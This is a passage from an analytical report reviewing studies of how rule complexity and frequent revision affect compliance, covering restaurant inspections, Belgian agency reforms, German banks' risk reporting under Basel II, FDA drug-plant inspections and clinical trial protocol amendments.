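Restaurant inspections provide a much larger record of real behaviour. Vanderbilt University's *Why some rules are meant to be broken* summarizes a study in which David Lehman, Bruce Cooil and Rangaraj Ramanujam asked whether some rules are easier to violate than others. They used 1,011 health inspections of 289 restaurants in Santa Monica, California, between 2007 and 2010. Every restaurant had to follow the same 86 food safety rules. Owners had good reason to comply, because inspectors arrived unannounced about every four months, marked each rule as met or violated, and gave a letter grade that the restaurant had to post near its front door.

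Lehman, Cooil and Ramanujam measured a rule's complexity in two ways. They counted its parts, which are the sections of state law it contains, and its links, which are the other rules whose violation could cause a violation of this one. The rule on clean food-contact surfaces, for instance, has four parts and five links, and inspectors found it violated in 12.9% of inspections. The average rule was violated in about 6% of inspections, which amounts to roughly five violations per visit across all rules.

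They then compared rules that had few parts or links with rules that had more, after adjusting for each rule's penalty and for differences between restaurants and between inspectors. The table shows how much the chance of a violation changed, in percentage points.

| Comparison | Rule met at the last inspection | Rule violated at the last inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Three parts instead of one | +1.2 | -0.6 (not significant) |
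| One link instead of none | +2.2 | +1.5 |
| Both | +3.4 | +0.9 (borderline) |

For rules that a restaurant had met last time, going from simple to complex in both parts and links raised the chance of a violation by 78%, from roughly 4.3% to 7.7%. Cooil calls this combination "super-additive", meaning that parts and links together raise the chance by more than the sum of their separate effects. At these typical values the difference is tiny, since the separate effects of 1.2 and 2.2 percentage points add up to roughly the whole 3.4-point increase. It would be larger for rules with many parts and many links.

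Rules with more sections probably produce more violations partly because they offer more ways to fail. A restaurant violates the whole rule if it fails any one section. If every section carried the same independent risk, a rule with three sections would be almost three times as likely to be violated as a rule with one, but the actual increase was far smaller. Either kitchens handle the individual sections of long rules rather well, or lawmakers tend to split easy requirements into more sections. The result shows that longer rules produce more violations, but not necessarily because length confuses people.

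Links also made violations harder to repair. A restaurant that had violated a rule was already about 6.8 percentage points more likely to violate it next time than one that had met it, and a link added another 1.5 points. Lehman, Cooil and Ramanujam suggest this is because staff look for the cause of a problem close to where it appears. If an inspector finds dirty chopping boards, for example, the manager may tell the cooks to scrub harder when the real fault is a dishwasher that never gets hot enough, which another rule covers. Vanderbilt University's summary also reports that restaurants were better at repairing violations of rules with more parts, but that estimate could be due to chance.

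The 86 rules did not change during the study, so it measured complexity alone. Lehman, Cooil and Ramanujam suggest that later research examine how many times a rule has been revised. Complexity is still indirectly connected to rule changes, because each new rule that authorities add to old ones can create links between them. If these links make violations hard to diagnose, ten amendments that each depend on an earlier rule could harm compliance more than ten that each replace a paragraph.

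Compliance is also easier to observe in restaurants than in laboratories or software companies, since an inspector with a thermometer can usually tell whether a kitchen is following the rules. Where regulators rely on a company's own experts to tell them whether a system is safe, the number of recorded violations might depend more on the experts' candour than on the rules.

Another food study, from the Cato Institute, examined an actual health code revision. Because some definitions changed, it tracked only 15 violations that stayed identical, using 95,087 inspections by 37 inspectors who worked both before and after the revision. A new checklist format had no appreciable effect on how the inspectors scored these violations. The result concerns inspectors, not restaurants, but researchers could use the same method to test whether a revision in one area distracts a company from rules that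 haven't changed.

### Agencies that reorganize again and again

Researchers at the University of Antwerp have studied repeated structural reform in government, including mergers, splits, new tasks, changes of legal status and moves from one ministry to another. Politicians usually impose these reforms from outside, and an agency may still be recovering from one when the next begins.

In *More reforms, less innovation?*, Wynen, Verhoest and Kleizen (2017) examined 45 public organizations in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium. They asked the head of each organization how strongly innovation, risk taking, experimentation and creativity characterized it, and turned the answers into a score from 0 to 1, which averaged 0.67. They then scored each organization's reform history using a database of Flemish public bodies. A merger or the loss of a unit counted for three points, a new legal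 status for two and a new name for one. They gave recent reforms much more weight than old ones and divided each total by the average for all the organizations.

Wynen and colleagues found that organizations with heavier reform histories had less innovative cultures. They estimated that an organization one standard deviation higher on the reform index would score about 0.04 lower on culture, a modest difference that was significant only at the 10% level. The result remained significant at that level when they lowered the scores of organizations whose heads claimed an innovative culture but made little use of techniques such as customer surveys and quality standards.

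The reform index is an odd measure of frequency because a merger one year before the survey counts a hundred times as much as one ten years before. An organization with a single recent major reform can therefore score far higher than one that politicians have reorganized every few years for decades. Wynen and colleagues report that a simple count of reforms gave similar results, which is reassuring. But scores on the index are also very uneven, averaging about 1.1 with a maximum of 16.3, so a few heavily reformed agencies could account for much of the pattern.

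Wynen and colleagues had only one measurement of the organizations' cultures, from a 2013 survey, so they could not track changes over time. Governments may reform an agency more often because it is already stagnant. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but think it unlikely to explain everything, because many of the reforms had political causes unrelated to the agency's performance.

Wynen, Verhoest and Kleizen's study of sick leave and other absence, *Are public organizations suffering from repetitive change injury?*, has a stronger design than the innovation study because it used a panel, observing the same organizations repeatedly. It found that intense sequences of reform raised absence rates disproportionately, and that the effects lasted longer than people often assume. This comes nearer to showing that changes close together do extra harm. Absence is also harder to embellish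 than a chief executive's opinion of the culture. But a panel can't rule out every other cause. For example, a budget crisis might cause both a string of reorganizations and more sick leave.

The most worrying finding for safety comes from *Legacies of the past* (Kleizen, 2020), which links repeated reform to defensive silence, in which employees keep quiet about controversial issues because speaking up seems risky. If a technician decides not to mention a doubtful valve, the compliance records won't show it. Crowding out would also reduce voluntary reports of near misses, so a researcher who observed such a fall would have to find out whether staff had stopped caring or had become afraid.

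The Antwerp researchers explain these effects with threat-rigidity theory, which holds that leaders who feel threatened centralize decisions, while their staff fall back on familiar routines and avoid standing out. Wynen and colleagues expect the resulting culture to value following rules over using judgement. If they are right, repeated upheaval could leave recorded compliance unchanged, or even improve it, while making people less willing to question a bad procedure. Their study of innovation did not measure centralization or rigidity, so it can't confirm this account. According to the University of Antwerp's own overview, little is known about why the effects occur. The findings it lists also come largely from the same team, so independent replication is important.

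Reorganization is probably more frightening than a rule change. A merger can take away someone's manager, colleagues, rank or job. A revised alarm limit changes a procedure, but the engineers who follow it can usually expect to keep all of these. A rule change can also cause a reorganization, for example when a company responds by creating a compliance department and moving safety decisions there from the engineering teams.

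## Bank records: how lenders responded to complex capital rules

A bank that understates the risk of its loans needs less capital, and outsiders can't easily detect it. German loan records provide unusually good evidence of how banks respond to that incentive. For several years, the same banks had some loans under an old capital rule and others under a new one, and they reported risk estimates for both. The new rule, Basel II, was more complex and relied on the banks' own estimates. It was also a single large reform, so the records provide a lot of evidence about complexity and self-reported risk but little about frequent change.

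### From a loan to a capital requirement

Basel I gave every ordinary company loan a risk weight of 100%, so a €100 loan required €8 of capital whoever the borrower was. Basel II kept the 8% minimum but let large banks help determine the weight. The bank estimates the probability that the borrower will default, or fail to pay its debts, within the next year, and enters it into the Basel Committee's formula for the risk weight. It multiplies the loan by this weight and by 8% to get the required capital.

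Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, report a median default probability of 0.38%. The formula gives that probability a risk weight of about 65%, so a €100 loan without collateral requires €5.20 of capital. If the true probability is 0.49%, the risk weight should be 73% and the requirement €5.84. Underreporting the probability by 0.11 percentage points therefore lowers the requirement by 64 cents, or 11%.

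Collateral reduces the weight of the part of the loan it secures. For example, if collateral with a weight of 35% covers half the loan and the other half has a weight of 65%, the loan's overall weight is 50% and the bank needs €4 of capital.

Banks could choose between two versions of this model-based approach. In the foundation version, they estimated only the probability of default. In the advanced version, they also estimated how much the borrower would owe at default and what share of that the bank would lose. Many banks ended up with more than 100 risk models containing thousands of parameters, which their staff had to keep checking and supervisors had to monitor. Banks could instead stay with the standard approach, which kept the 100% weight for almost all German company loans.

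Regulators set the formula so that model-based requirements would be slightly lower on average, to compensate banks for the cost of the models. A lower requirement alone therefore does not show gaming. A better test is whether borrowers defaulted more often than the banks predicted.

### The same banks under two rules

Basel II took effect in Germany in 2007. Behn, Haselmann and Vig used records of exposures of at least €1.5 million from the large-loan register at the Bundesbank, the country's central bank. Of the 1,603 banks in their sample, 45 chose the model-based approach, and those banks made about half of the loans.

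The 45 banks had to move nearly all their loans to the new approach, typically within five years. They moved one portfolio at a time because supervisors had to approve each risk model, and a bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years. Supervisors delayed approving models that performed poorly or lacked data, and they didn't have enough staff to examine every model at once. Once a portfolio had moved, the bank could not move it back or remove individual loans from the new approach.

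During the transition, the banks reported default probabilities for both groups of loans, but only the estimates for loans that had moved affected their capital requirements. The table shows averages for 2008 to 2012.

| | Loans still under the standard approach | Loans under the model-based approach |
|---|---|---|
| Default probability reported by the bank | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Loans that defaulted within a year | 2.2% | 2.6% |
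| Risk weight under the Basel II formula | 59% | 49% |
| Estimated interest rate | 7.9% | 8.8% |

Banks underpredicted defaults by about 0.8 percentage points where the estimates determined their capital requirements, but the same banks overpredicted defaults by about 0.4 points where the estimates had no such effect. The 2021 figures vary by year, with an underprediction of 1.5 points during the 2008 downturn and 0.3 points in 2010. A 2014 working-paper version, also called *The limits of model-based regulation*, put the underprediction at 0.5 to 1 percentage points. The abstract of the version that Behn, Haselmann and Vig published in the *Journal of Finance* (2022) no longer gives a figure, but it reports the same systematic underreporting and says it was greater at banks that gained more.

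The two groups of loans might have gone to different kinds of companies, so Behn and colleagues looked at companies that borrowed from two of the 45 banks, where only one bank had moved its loan to the model-based approach yet. A default probability describes the company, not the particular loan, so the two banks should have arrived at similar numbers. But for the same company in the same year, the estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower than those that didn't. The difference remained after adjusting for each bank's general optimism or pessimism that year.

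Another possible objection is that banks first moved the portfolios whose models happened to be optimistic. Behn and colleagues reply that the approved models were better than the others at distinguishing companies that later defaulted from those that didn't, so they should also have predicted default rates better. This is only a partial answer, because a model can rank companies perfectly and still underestimate each one's probability of default. The paper's tests within the model-based group are more convincing, since they don't depend on which portfolios moved first.

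### More underreporting where banks gained more

Under the Basel II formula, required capital rises most steeply with default probability for the safest borrowers, so a small reduction in an already low probability saves a lot of capital. Behn and colleagues divided the model-based loans into four equal groups by reported default probability, then calculated how much capital each €100 of unsecured lending would have required if banks had reported the actual default rate.

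| Reported default probability | Actual defaults compared with reported | Capital per €100 from reported figures | Capital per €100 from actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 times as high | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 times | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 times | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 times | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Sorting loans this way exaggerates the pattern, because if a bank badly underestimates a company's risk, even through an honest mistake, the loan ends up in one of the lower groups. But Behn and colleagues also ranked companies by the average of the banks' earliest estimates, and the underprediction was still larger for companies that looked safer.

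They estimate that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. The lowest group accounts for €24.4 billion of this. The calculation is rough and covers a period that includes a recession, but even half that amount would be a large shortfall.

Banks short of capital also had more to gain from low risk estimates, and they reported lower default probabilities than better-capitalized banks did for the same company in the same year. Among loans from the best-capitalized banks, the underprediction of defaults disappeared and even reversed. Banks that earned more of their income from lending also reported lower probabilities than banks with large investment-banking businesses.

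The German banks' errors mostly reduced their capital requirements and were larger where the reduction was worth more. If complexity had merely confused the banks, they should have erred in both directions. Participants in Colliard and Georg's experiment also miscalculated capital requirements, but they had no reason to prefer a low answer. The banks' errors were regulatory arbitrage, at least in effect, because the loans remained as risky as before.

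### How much the banks knew

The interest rates suggest that the banks knew more about the risk than they reported. The banks charged more for model-based loans than for loans still under the standard approach, even to the same company. A lender that really thought a company was safer would normally charge it less.

The evidence on interest rates is thinner than the evidence on defaults. The loan register does not record interest rates, so Behn and colleagues worked them out from repayment patterns and companies' total interest payments. They could do this for 11,759 of almost 300,000 yearly loan observations. Differences in interest rates can also reflect a bank's bargaining power.

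They also consider a less deliberate explanation. When several banks compete for a company's business, the one with the most optimistic model may offer the best terms and win. Its new loans would then default more often than it predicted, even though nobody meant to deceive the supervisor. But this explanation alone doesn't account for the higher interest rates, because an optimistic bank should win customers by charging less.

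The timing of the errors suggests how underreporting could have happened. The errors were concentrated in new lending, and banks did not lower their estimates for existing customers when a portfolio moved. By 2009, estimates for loans made in the first 12 months after the reform underpredicted defaults by 0.8 percentage points more than estimates for loans made in the 12 months before it, and by 2010 the difference was 1 point. Loans still under the standard approach showed no such change.

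Risk models use a company's accounts, but they can also include judgements about, for example, the quality of its management. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks had less reason to record unfavourable judgements after the reform. A loan officer could leave out a doubt about a company's director and still follow the approved procedure. If the officer then considered that doubt when setting the interest rate, the bank's formal risk estimate left out information that the bank used in its daily lending. The records don't show who in the bank knew about this, and Behn and colleagues do not suggest that the banks committed fraud.

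Supervisors were poorly placed to notice this because they checked hundreds of models, mostly one at a time, so each check involved far fewer loans than the later research did. They also didn't see the interest rates. Behn and colleagues say their results fit both this explanation and regulatory capture, in which supervisors serve the interests of the banks they oversee.

### Trading risk and securitization

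Behn and colleagues cite three other papers that confirm their findings in different settings. In one, *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (2014), Plosser and Santos compared American banks' estimates of default risk on loans they had made jointly. Banks with less capital tended to report a lower risk.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng found a similar pattern in trading in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2017). A bank reports a daily loss that its trading should exceed on only about one day in 100, and this figure helps determine its capital requirement. When a bank's capital fell, its losses exceeded the reported figure more often in the following quarter. Trading losses appear within days, while a loan may take years to fail, so researchers can check these reports much sooner.

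Banks could also exploit rules that did not depend on their own risk estimates. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many banks moved assets such as mortgages and other loans into separate companies, which paid for them by selling short-term debt that the banks guaranteed. In *Securitization without Risk Transfer* (2013), Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez found that banks, especially those with little capital, had designed the guarantees to reduce their capital requirements. When investors stopped buying the debt in 2007, the banks bore most of the losses. The rules treated the risk as largely gone because of the legal form of the guarantees, so no longer letting banks estimate their own risk would not have closed this loophole.

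These studies cover different assets and use different methods, so the German result is unlikely to be a quirk of one register's data. None of them measures how often the rules changed.

### Where banks did not exploit the rules

Underreporting was far from universal. Banks that already held plenty of capital had little to gain from it, and on average they did not underpredict defaults. Larger banks among the 45 also reported higher default probabilities than smaller ones for the same company, although one might expect them to have more staff able to exploit the models. Behn and colleagues note that larger banks may instead have reduced their capital requirements in other ways, such as by underestimating their losses after a default.

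Banks also seem to have underreported risk less where supervisors could detect it by comparing the estimates with something else. Underreporting was weaker for the 0.1% of companies in the sample that had a credit rating from an outside agency, because a very low estimate would have stood out against the rating. Banks also did not suddenly lower their estimates for existing loans, which supervisors could easily have spotted. However, the group of rated companies is very small, and they probably differ from other companies in ways that also make their risk easier to estimate.

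### Complex rules and simple limits

One argument for complex capital rules is that Basel I encouraged risky lending. It required the same capital for a loan to a company whatever the borrower's risk, so a bank could earn more on that capital by lending to riskier companies at higher interest rates. Basel II linked capital to risk partly to remove this incentive.

The German models could distinguish better from worse borrowers, even though they underestimated the overall level of defaults. After the reform, the 45 banks expanded lending most to companies with low estimated risk, as regulators had intended, but the estimates were least reliable for these companies. Behn and colleagues acknowledge that the reform may still have improved how banks distributed credit, and they don't weigh that benefit against the lost capital.

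The rule was meant to make the financial system safer, but its complexity also favoured large banks, whose failure would do the most damage to that system. Large banks could spread the cost of the models over many loans. The banks that adopted the models increased their lending by about 9% relative to the others.

Advocates of simple rules argue that a cruder measure can work better if supervisors can enforce it. One such measure is the leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its total assets and some other commitments, without weighting them by risk. If the minimum is 5%, a bank needs €5 of capital for every €100 it lends, however low it estimates the borrower's risk of default.

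But a leverage ratio has the same weakness as Basel I, because €100 of government bonds also requires €5 of capital. If the leverage ratio is the limit that constrains a bank, the bank has a reason to replace the bonds with riskier loans that earn more. American regulators made a similar argument when they loosened a leverage requirement for the largest banks. According to Retail Banker International, they wanted to stop discouraging low-risk activities such as dealing in US government bonds.

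The new version took effect on April 1, 2026, and banks could adopt it from January. Markets Media's *U.S. Agencies Issue Final Rule to Modify Regulatory Capital* reports that it reduces the affected parent companies' requirements by less than 2% in total, and those of the banks they own by more. In October, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said that banks were using the extra room to hold more government bonds (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman says eSLR reform has boosted bond market function*). Regulators wanted this response, but Bowman has an interest in the reform's success, and banks might have bought some of these bonds anyway.

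A simple limit can also serve as a backstop to a detailed rule, restricting how far that rule can reduce a bank's capital. The last part of Basel III, agreed in 2017, stops a bank's models from reducing its total risk-weighted assets below a floor of 72.5% of what the standard approach would give. If the standard approach requires €8 billion of capital, the models can't reduce that below €5.8 billion. The package also sets minimum default probabilities, which limits underreporting where the German banks gained most from it. A bank can still game its models down to the floor, but understating risk further doesn't reduce the capital it must hold.

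Behn and colleagues favour simpler rules, but they criticise some features of Basel III and support others. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, Behn, Haselmann and Vig argued that it added further complexity to a model-based system and was unlikely to increase stability. In the 2021 paper, they say their findings support its limits on banks' discretion. These positions are compatible because a floor on capital requirements adds another calculation but also gives banks less to gain from manipulating the existing ones.

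The German reform introduced complexity and self-reporting together, so the data can't show which did more harm. Loans under the advanced version, where banks estimated more of the inputs themselves, had lower risk weights but higher losses than loans under the foundation version. That is consistent with discretion being a problem, but the advanced version was also more complex, and the differences were mostly not statistically significant in the strictest comparisons.

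Behn and colleagues doubt that having supervisors supply the models would solve the problem. Once banks know which measurements determine their capital, they can choose loans that look safer on those measurements than they are. Using supervisors' models would remove the most direct way for banks to understate risk, but banks could still look for borrowers who are riskier than the models estimate.

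### American revisions since 2023

A new American proposal might help separate the two explanations. Banks with at least $700 billion in assets must currently make two parallel capital calculations. On March 19, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies proposed replacing these with a single one, according to Orrick's *Federal banking regulators propose updates to modernize regulatory capital framework* (2026). RegAlert's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026) reports that this would remove banks' internal models for credit risk and for operational risk, which covers losses from, for example, fraud and system failures. Capital would still depend on risk, but banks would no longer supply their own default probabilities to the formula. If the gap between predicted and actual losses then shrank, that would suggest self-reporting had been a large part of the problem.

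Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) describes this proposal as the second full attempt to implement the 2017 package in the United States.

| Date | Step | Projected change in large banks' capital requirements |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Agencies publish a first proposal | 16% increase |
| September 2024 | The Fed's vice chair for supervision outlines a softer version | 9% increase |
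| March 2026 | Agencies propose to rescind the 2023 plan and replace it | About 5% decrease |

The two increases come from EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026), and the decrease comes from *美联储放宽大型银行资本规则 银行业获重大胜利* (2026), published by the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN. The percentages are not strictly comparable because the 2024 figure covers only the very largest banks, but they still went from increases to a decrease within three years.

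On December 1, 2026, Bowman told Congress that the Fed expected to finish the rules soon. *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter, reports that the Fed scheduled a vote for December 10 and that the largest banks would have five years to phase in the new calculation.

The 2023 and 2024 plans never became binding, so they did not add to the frequency of rule changes, but they did create regulatory uncertainty. A bank that built systems for the 2023 version may have to discard some of that work, while a bank that waited saved the expense. The March 2026 proposal gave no deadline, and Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) warned in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* that without one, risk teams would struggle to get resources to begin. Wolak (2026) reported in *Banking, housing finance groups urge Basel III capital rule changes* that industry groups asked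 in June for a start no earlier than 2028. Some of them may mainly want to delay a cost, but a known start date would also help the staff who have to do the work.

Binding changes to the main Basel framework have been too rare to show what frequent revision does. The latest began with the first parts of Basel III, after the 2008 crisis. Banks had years to study each version, and German banks were underreporting risk within a year or two of Basel II taking effect. Revising a rule every two years would not have prevented underreporting that began that quickly, unless each revision also removed the opportunity for it.

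The German records also offer limited evidence on whether banks game a rule more as it ages. In 2008, banks underpredicted defaults by 1.6 percentage points more on model-based loans than on loans still under the standard approach. By 2012, the difference had fallen to 1.0 point. It should have grown if banks had been steadily getting better at exploiting the formula. Banks had to check their approved models every year and adjust them when the results did not match actual defaults, which may have narrowed the difference. But the mix of loans also changed as more portfolios moved to the model-based approach, and the comparison covers only five years under one rule.

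Some American bank rules have also become outdated without banks gaming them. EconoTimes reports that some of the Fed's dollar thresholds have stayed the same for four decades, so inflation and economic growth push banks across them even when the banks' relative size and risk have not changed. The Fed is developing a proposal to adjust these thresholds every five years. The rules would then change more often, but banks would know years in advance when each change was coming.

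## Drug industry records: inspections, trial amendments and quality surveys

Clinical trials come closer than bank rules to showing the effects of frequent revision, because sponsors now amend the average trial protocol about three times. FDA inspectors, by contrast, return repeatedly to the same drug factories under much the same written rules, so their findings show how well staff follow procedures that are not changing.

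### How plants drift between inspections

In *Decay, Shock, and Renewal*, Anand, Gray and Siemsen (2012) studied the routines that drug plants worldwide use to maintain product quality. They couldn't watch staff at work, so they relied on outcomes in FDA inspection records. The FDA's *Pharmaceutical Inspections and Compliance* defines three grades of outcome. "No action indicated" means the plant's compliance is acceptable. "Voluntary action indicated" means inspectors found objectionable conditions but the FDA leaves the plant to correct them. "Official action indicated" means compliance is unacceptable.

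Anand and colleagues looked for decay, a tendency for adherence to worsen as time passes since the last inspection. If a plant with a clean record is more likely to get a bad grade when inspectors return after four years than after one, its routines have probably decayed. They used the logarithm of the elapsed time in their statistical model, so an increase from one year to two counts the same as an increase from two years to four.

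They found that decay was widespread, that it varied a lot from plant to plant, and that inspections halted it. Siemsen concludes in the Medical Industry Leadership Institute's *Better, But for How Long?* (2014) that the longer a plant has gone without an inspection, the more likely it is to need one. Anand blames complacency, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Tendency of operational routines to falter is widespread but fixable*. Managers might also tighten procedures for the inspector and deliberately relax them afterwards, as in the model by Abdurakhmonov, Bolton and Ridge, and inspection grades can't distinguish this from complacency.

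The journal later published an *Erratum* that changes only one estimate in the study's table of results, from -0.037 to 0.037. That estimate measures how the effect of elapsed time differed for plants whose previous grade was "voluntary action indicated", so the original table had the direction of the difference wrong.

Long gaps between inspections might go with bad grades for other reasons. An inspector who arrives after four years has four years of records to search, and may find more violations even if the plant's error rate hasn't changed. Grades also depend on the inspector. Pharma Manufacturing describes research by Macher in which FDA investigators became 7% more likely to detect non-compliance after completing the agency's basic drug course. The same research found that the FDA was 13% more likely to inspect plants that had received the worst grade. This would shorten the gaps at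 poorly run plants, so the data should understate any decay in compliance between inspections.

Richard Manning, an economist at the consulting firm Bates White, points out other limits in a commentary published with Siemsen's summary. The data did not allow comparisons beyond the United States and Europe, although drug manufacturing was growing quickly in Asia. Manning also wanted to know whether routines decay faster at makers of generic drugs, which have thin profit margins. The study found less decay at larger firms with several plants than at firms with only one.

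Mergers appeared to cause decay, but acquisitions halted it. Anand suggests that staff in a merger are distracted by fears for their jobs and by struggles over who is in charge and how to do things. In the acquisitions studied, a healthier company usually bought a weaker one and may have brought better quality controls. This adds to the Antwerp research on repeated reorganization by suggesting that a reorganization may do less damage, or even help, if staff quickly learn whose procedures apply and those procedures are better than the old ones.

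The main lesson about rule changes is that adherence also slips without them. If violations rise by five percentage points in the year after a revision, some of that rise might have happened anyway, so researchers need a comparison group whose rules stayed the same. In the drug industry, even unrevised rules are only roughly constant, because the standard of "current" good practice can rise.

An inspection directs attention back to a procedure that staff already know, but a rule revision also makes them learn a new one, so it doesn't follow that regulators should revise rules to keep people alert. Companies can renew attention themselves, for instance through the mock inspections with senior managers that Anand and colleagues discuss.

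### The pandemic pause and familiar inspectors

The FDA paused many inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic, which gave researchers another chance to study whether adherence declines between inspections. *FDA's lack of onsite inspections may have compromised drug quality, study says* (Eglovitch, 2023) describes an analysis, led by Duke University economist Emily Cuddy, of inspections from 2012 to 2022. Her team found that adherence tended to be lower when more time had passed since the last inspection, as in the earlier study.

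In 2022 the FDA carried out 79% fewer foreign inspections and 35% fewer domestic ones than in 2019, according to The FDA Group's *New Study Finds FDA's Inspection Pause May Have Compromised Drug Quality*. In 2019, 14% of domestic inspections and 9% of foreign ones ended in the worst grade, and by 2021 both shares had doubled. But the FDA had changed how it chose plants to visit, and Cuddy's team suggests that this may explain the increase. If the agency sent its few inspectors to the most worrying plants, the share of bad grades would have risen even if no plant had got worse.

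Inspectors may also become complacent. Citeline's *BFFs With FDA?* reports on a study of medical device makers in which the risk of a product recall rose by 57% after the same investigator's third audit of a firm. This may be because investigators look less closely at firms they know well. If so, sending a different inspector could renew attention without giving staff new rules to learn.

### What plants do after a bad grade

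Correcting violations takes time that staff could spend on production. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that drugs made at a plant tended to run short soon after the plant received the FDA's worst inspection grade. This seemed to support the worry that having to make corrections leaves staff too little attention for other important work.

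Wang, Anand and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Obligatory Responses to FDA Inspection Outcomes and Future Drug Shortages*. They point out that a badly run plant is likely to receive a bad grade and to have supply breakdowns, so the two would occur together even if the grade had no effect. They therefore used instrumental variables, a method that relies on something that influences the grade but is otherwise unconnected with shortages. For example, if the FDA assigned strict and lenient inspectors to plants by lottery, researchers could compare later shortages at the two groups of plants without worrying about which were better run to begin with.

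Their data covered about 20 years of inspections. Gies Business' *Study* (2025), a summary from Wang and Anand's business school, reports that a "voluntary action indicated" grade made a shortage in the next 12 months 77.2% less likely, and an "official action indicated" grade made it 96.4% less likely. If a plant would otherwise have had a 10% chance of a shortage, these grades would lower it to about 2.3% and 0.4%, respectively.

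These effects are surprisingly large, and their direction is probably more reliable than their size. The FDA very rarely gives its worst grade, so the larger estimate depends on few cases. Instrumental-variable estimates can also be wrong if the chosen factor affects shortages in some other way. The FDA has had a duty to reduce shortages since 2012, and it might monitor supply more closely from a plant it has just criticised.

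Still, the result suggests that many plants responded with substantive compliance, since repairing an unreliable process could improve both quality and output, while a new policy document would not keep a filling line running. The result also weakens the simplest version of the attention argument, in which every hour spent on compliance is lost to everything else. But an inspection report lists faults that a particular plant needs to correct, whereas a revision to a general rule may require just as much work from plants that had no fault. The study did not measure the effects of such revisions.

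### How often trial protocols change

Clinical trial staff work under rules that change more often. The Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development in Boston has counted protocol amendments for more than a decade. Its latest large study, *New Benchmarks on Protocol Amendment Practices, Trends and their Impact* (Getz, Smith and colleagues, 2024), analysed 950 protocols and 2,188 amendments from 16 drug companies and contract research organizations, which run trials for sponsors. The share of protocols with at least one amendment had risen from 57% in 2015 to 76%, and the average number of amendments per protocol had risen from 2.1 to 3.3.

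The 3.3 average must rest on a different count, because dividing 2,188 amendments by 950 protocols gives 2.3. Sources also differ on which amendments the average includes. In Applied Clinical Trials' *Shining a Light on the Inefficiencies in Amendment Implementation* (2023), Getz applies it to substantial amendments, which are changes to the worldwide protocol that need approval from the company, a regulator and an oversight body such as an ethics committee. CenterWatch's *Protocol Amendments Continue to Increase, Report Shows* says it covers amendments of any type.

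Putting an amendment into effect takes 260 days on average, from when the sponsor identifies the need for a change to the last ethics approval. For 215 of those days, some hospitals have approval for the new version and others are still waiting, so patients in the same trial may receive different tests or face different entry criteria. If a trial had 3.3 amendments that never overlapped, its hospitals would spend about 710 days (3.3 × 215) on different versions. If the amendments did overlap, three or more versions could be in use at once.

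Fewer than 2% of amendments paused recruitment or halted the trial, so work usually continues while an amendment is being processed. Urgent safety changes don't have to wait for approval, but American rules require researchers to notify the FDA and the ethics committee afterwards, according to UCSF's *Protocol Amendments*.

Hospital staff report in *Navigating Protocol Amendments* (Cole and Thurmond, 2026) that sites often learn of an amendment before they receive all the documents they need to carry it out, such as an updated budget. Some sites hold back an amendment until they have finished processing the previous one, which is sensible when attention is limited but keeps the older version in use for longer. Others start work before the sponsor has agreed to pay for it. Leaders of some high-performing sites are considering leaving trials or refusing future work with sponsors that handle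 amendments badly.

These accounts come from workshops run by WCG, which sells services to the trial industry and employs Cole, so they may overstate the problem. They also suggest that much of the burden comes from budgets and contracts rather than from learning new procedures. At a workshop with 122 representatives of sites and sponsors, participants raised budgets and contracts 82 times, the effect on patients 47 times and limited resources 32 times. Sending the protocol, budget and contract together would relieve some of this burden even if the number of amendments stayed the same.

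### Who asks for an amendment, and why

Although trial staff must follow amendments, these are rarely changes in the law. A regulator may request an amendment, for instance by asking for an extra heart test, but the request normally applies to a single trial. The Tufts figures therefore measure how often trial staff must adjust to changes, and provide little evidence of how often regulators revise general rules.

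Sponsors also make many amendments in response to something they have learned. *Protocol Amendments* (Getz, 2011) summarizes an earlier Tufts study of 3,410 protocols, in which new safety information was the most common cause, at 19.5% of amendments. Requests from regulators accounted for 18.6%, changes in strategy for 18.4%, design flaws for 11.3% and recruitment difficulties for 9%. By 2022, regulators' requests and changes in strategy had become the most common reasons.

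A protocol with no amendments is therefore not necessarily safer. If early patients develop liver damage, leaving the dose unchanged would spare staff some retraining but expose later patients to the same harm. A more useful goal is to prevent avoidable amendments, such as those that fix errors a careful review would have caught. Companies rated 34% of amendments as at least partly avoidable in the earlier study, but only 23% in the later one. The companies were rating their own amendments, though, and most project managers are reluctant to report that they could have prevented an expensive mistake.

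The timing of amendments suggests that sponsors could avoid more of them. About a quarter of substantial amendments in the later study came before the first patient's first visit, so hospitals had to process corrections to protocols they had not yet used. Getz cites industry insiders who attribute these early amendments partly to haste in finishing protocols.

### Whether amendments lead to mistakes

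If frequent changes make a protocol harder to follow, amendments should lead to more deviations from it. A deviation may be as minor as a visit two days late or as serious as enrolling someone for whom the drug is dangerous. Cole and Thurmond state that amendments increase deviations significantly but give no figures.

The table compares protocol amendments and deviations by trial phase, which gives a first indication of whether the two are related. Phase I trials are early tests, usually on small groups, and phase III trials are the large ones that companies rely on for approval. The amendment figures come from CenterWatch's account of the 2022 data. The deviation figures come from an older sample of 187 protocols, reported in *Doubling Down on Protocol Amendments and Deviations* (Getz) and *Benchmarking Protocol Deviations and Their Variation by Major Disease Categories* (Getz, Smith and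 colleagues, 2022).

| Phase | Protocols with a substantial amendment | Average amendments | Average deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 67% | 3.1 | 8.7 |
| II | 89% | 3.3 | 75 |
| III | 82% | 3.5 | 119 |

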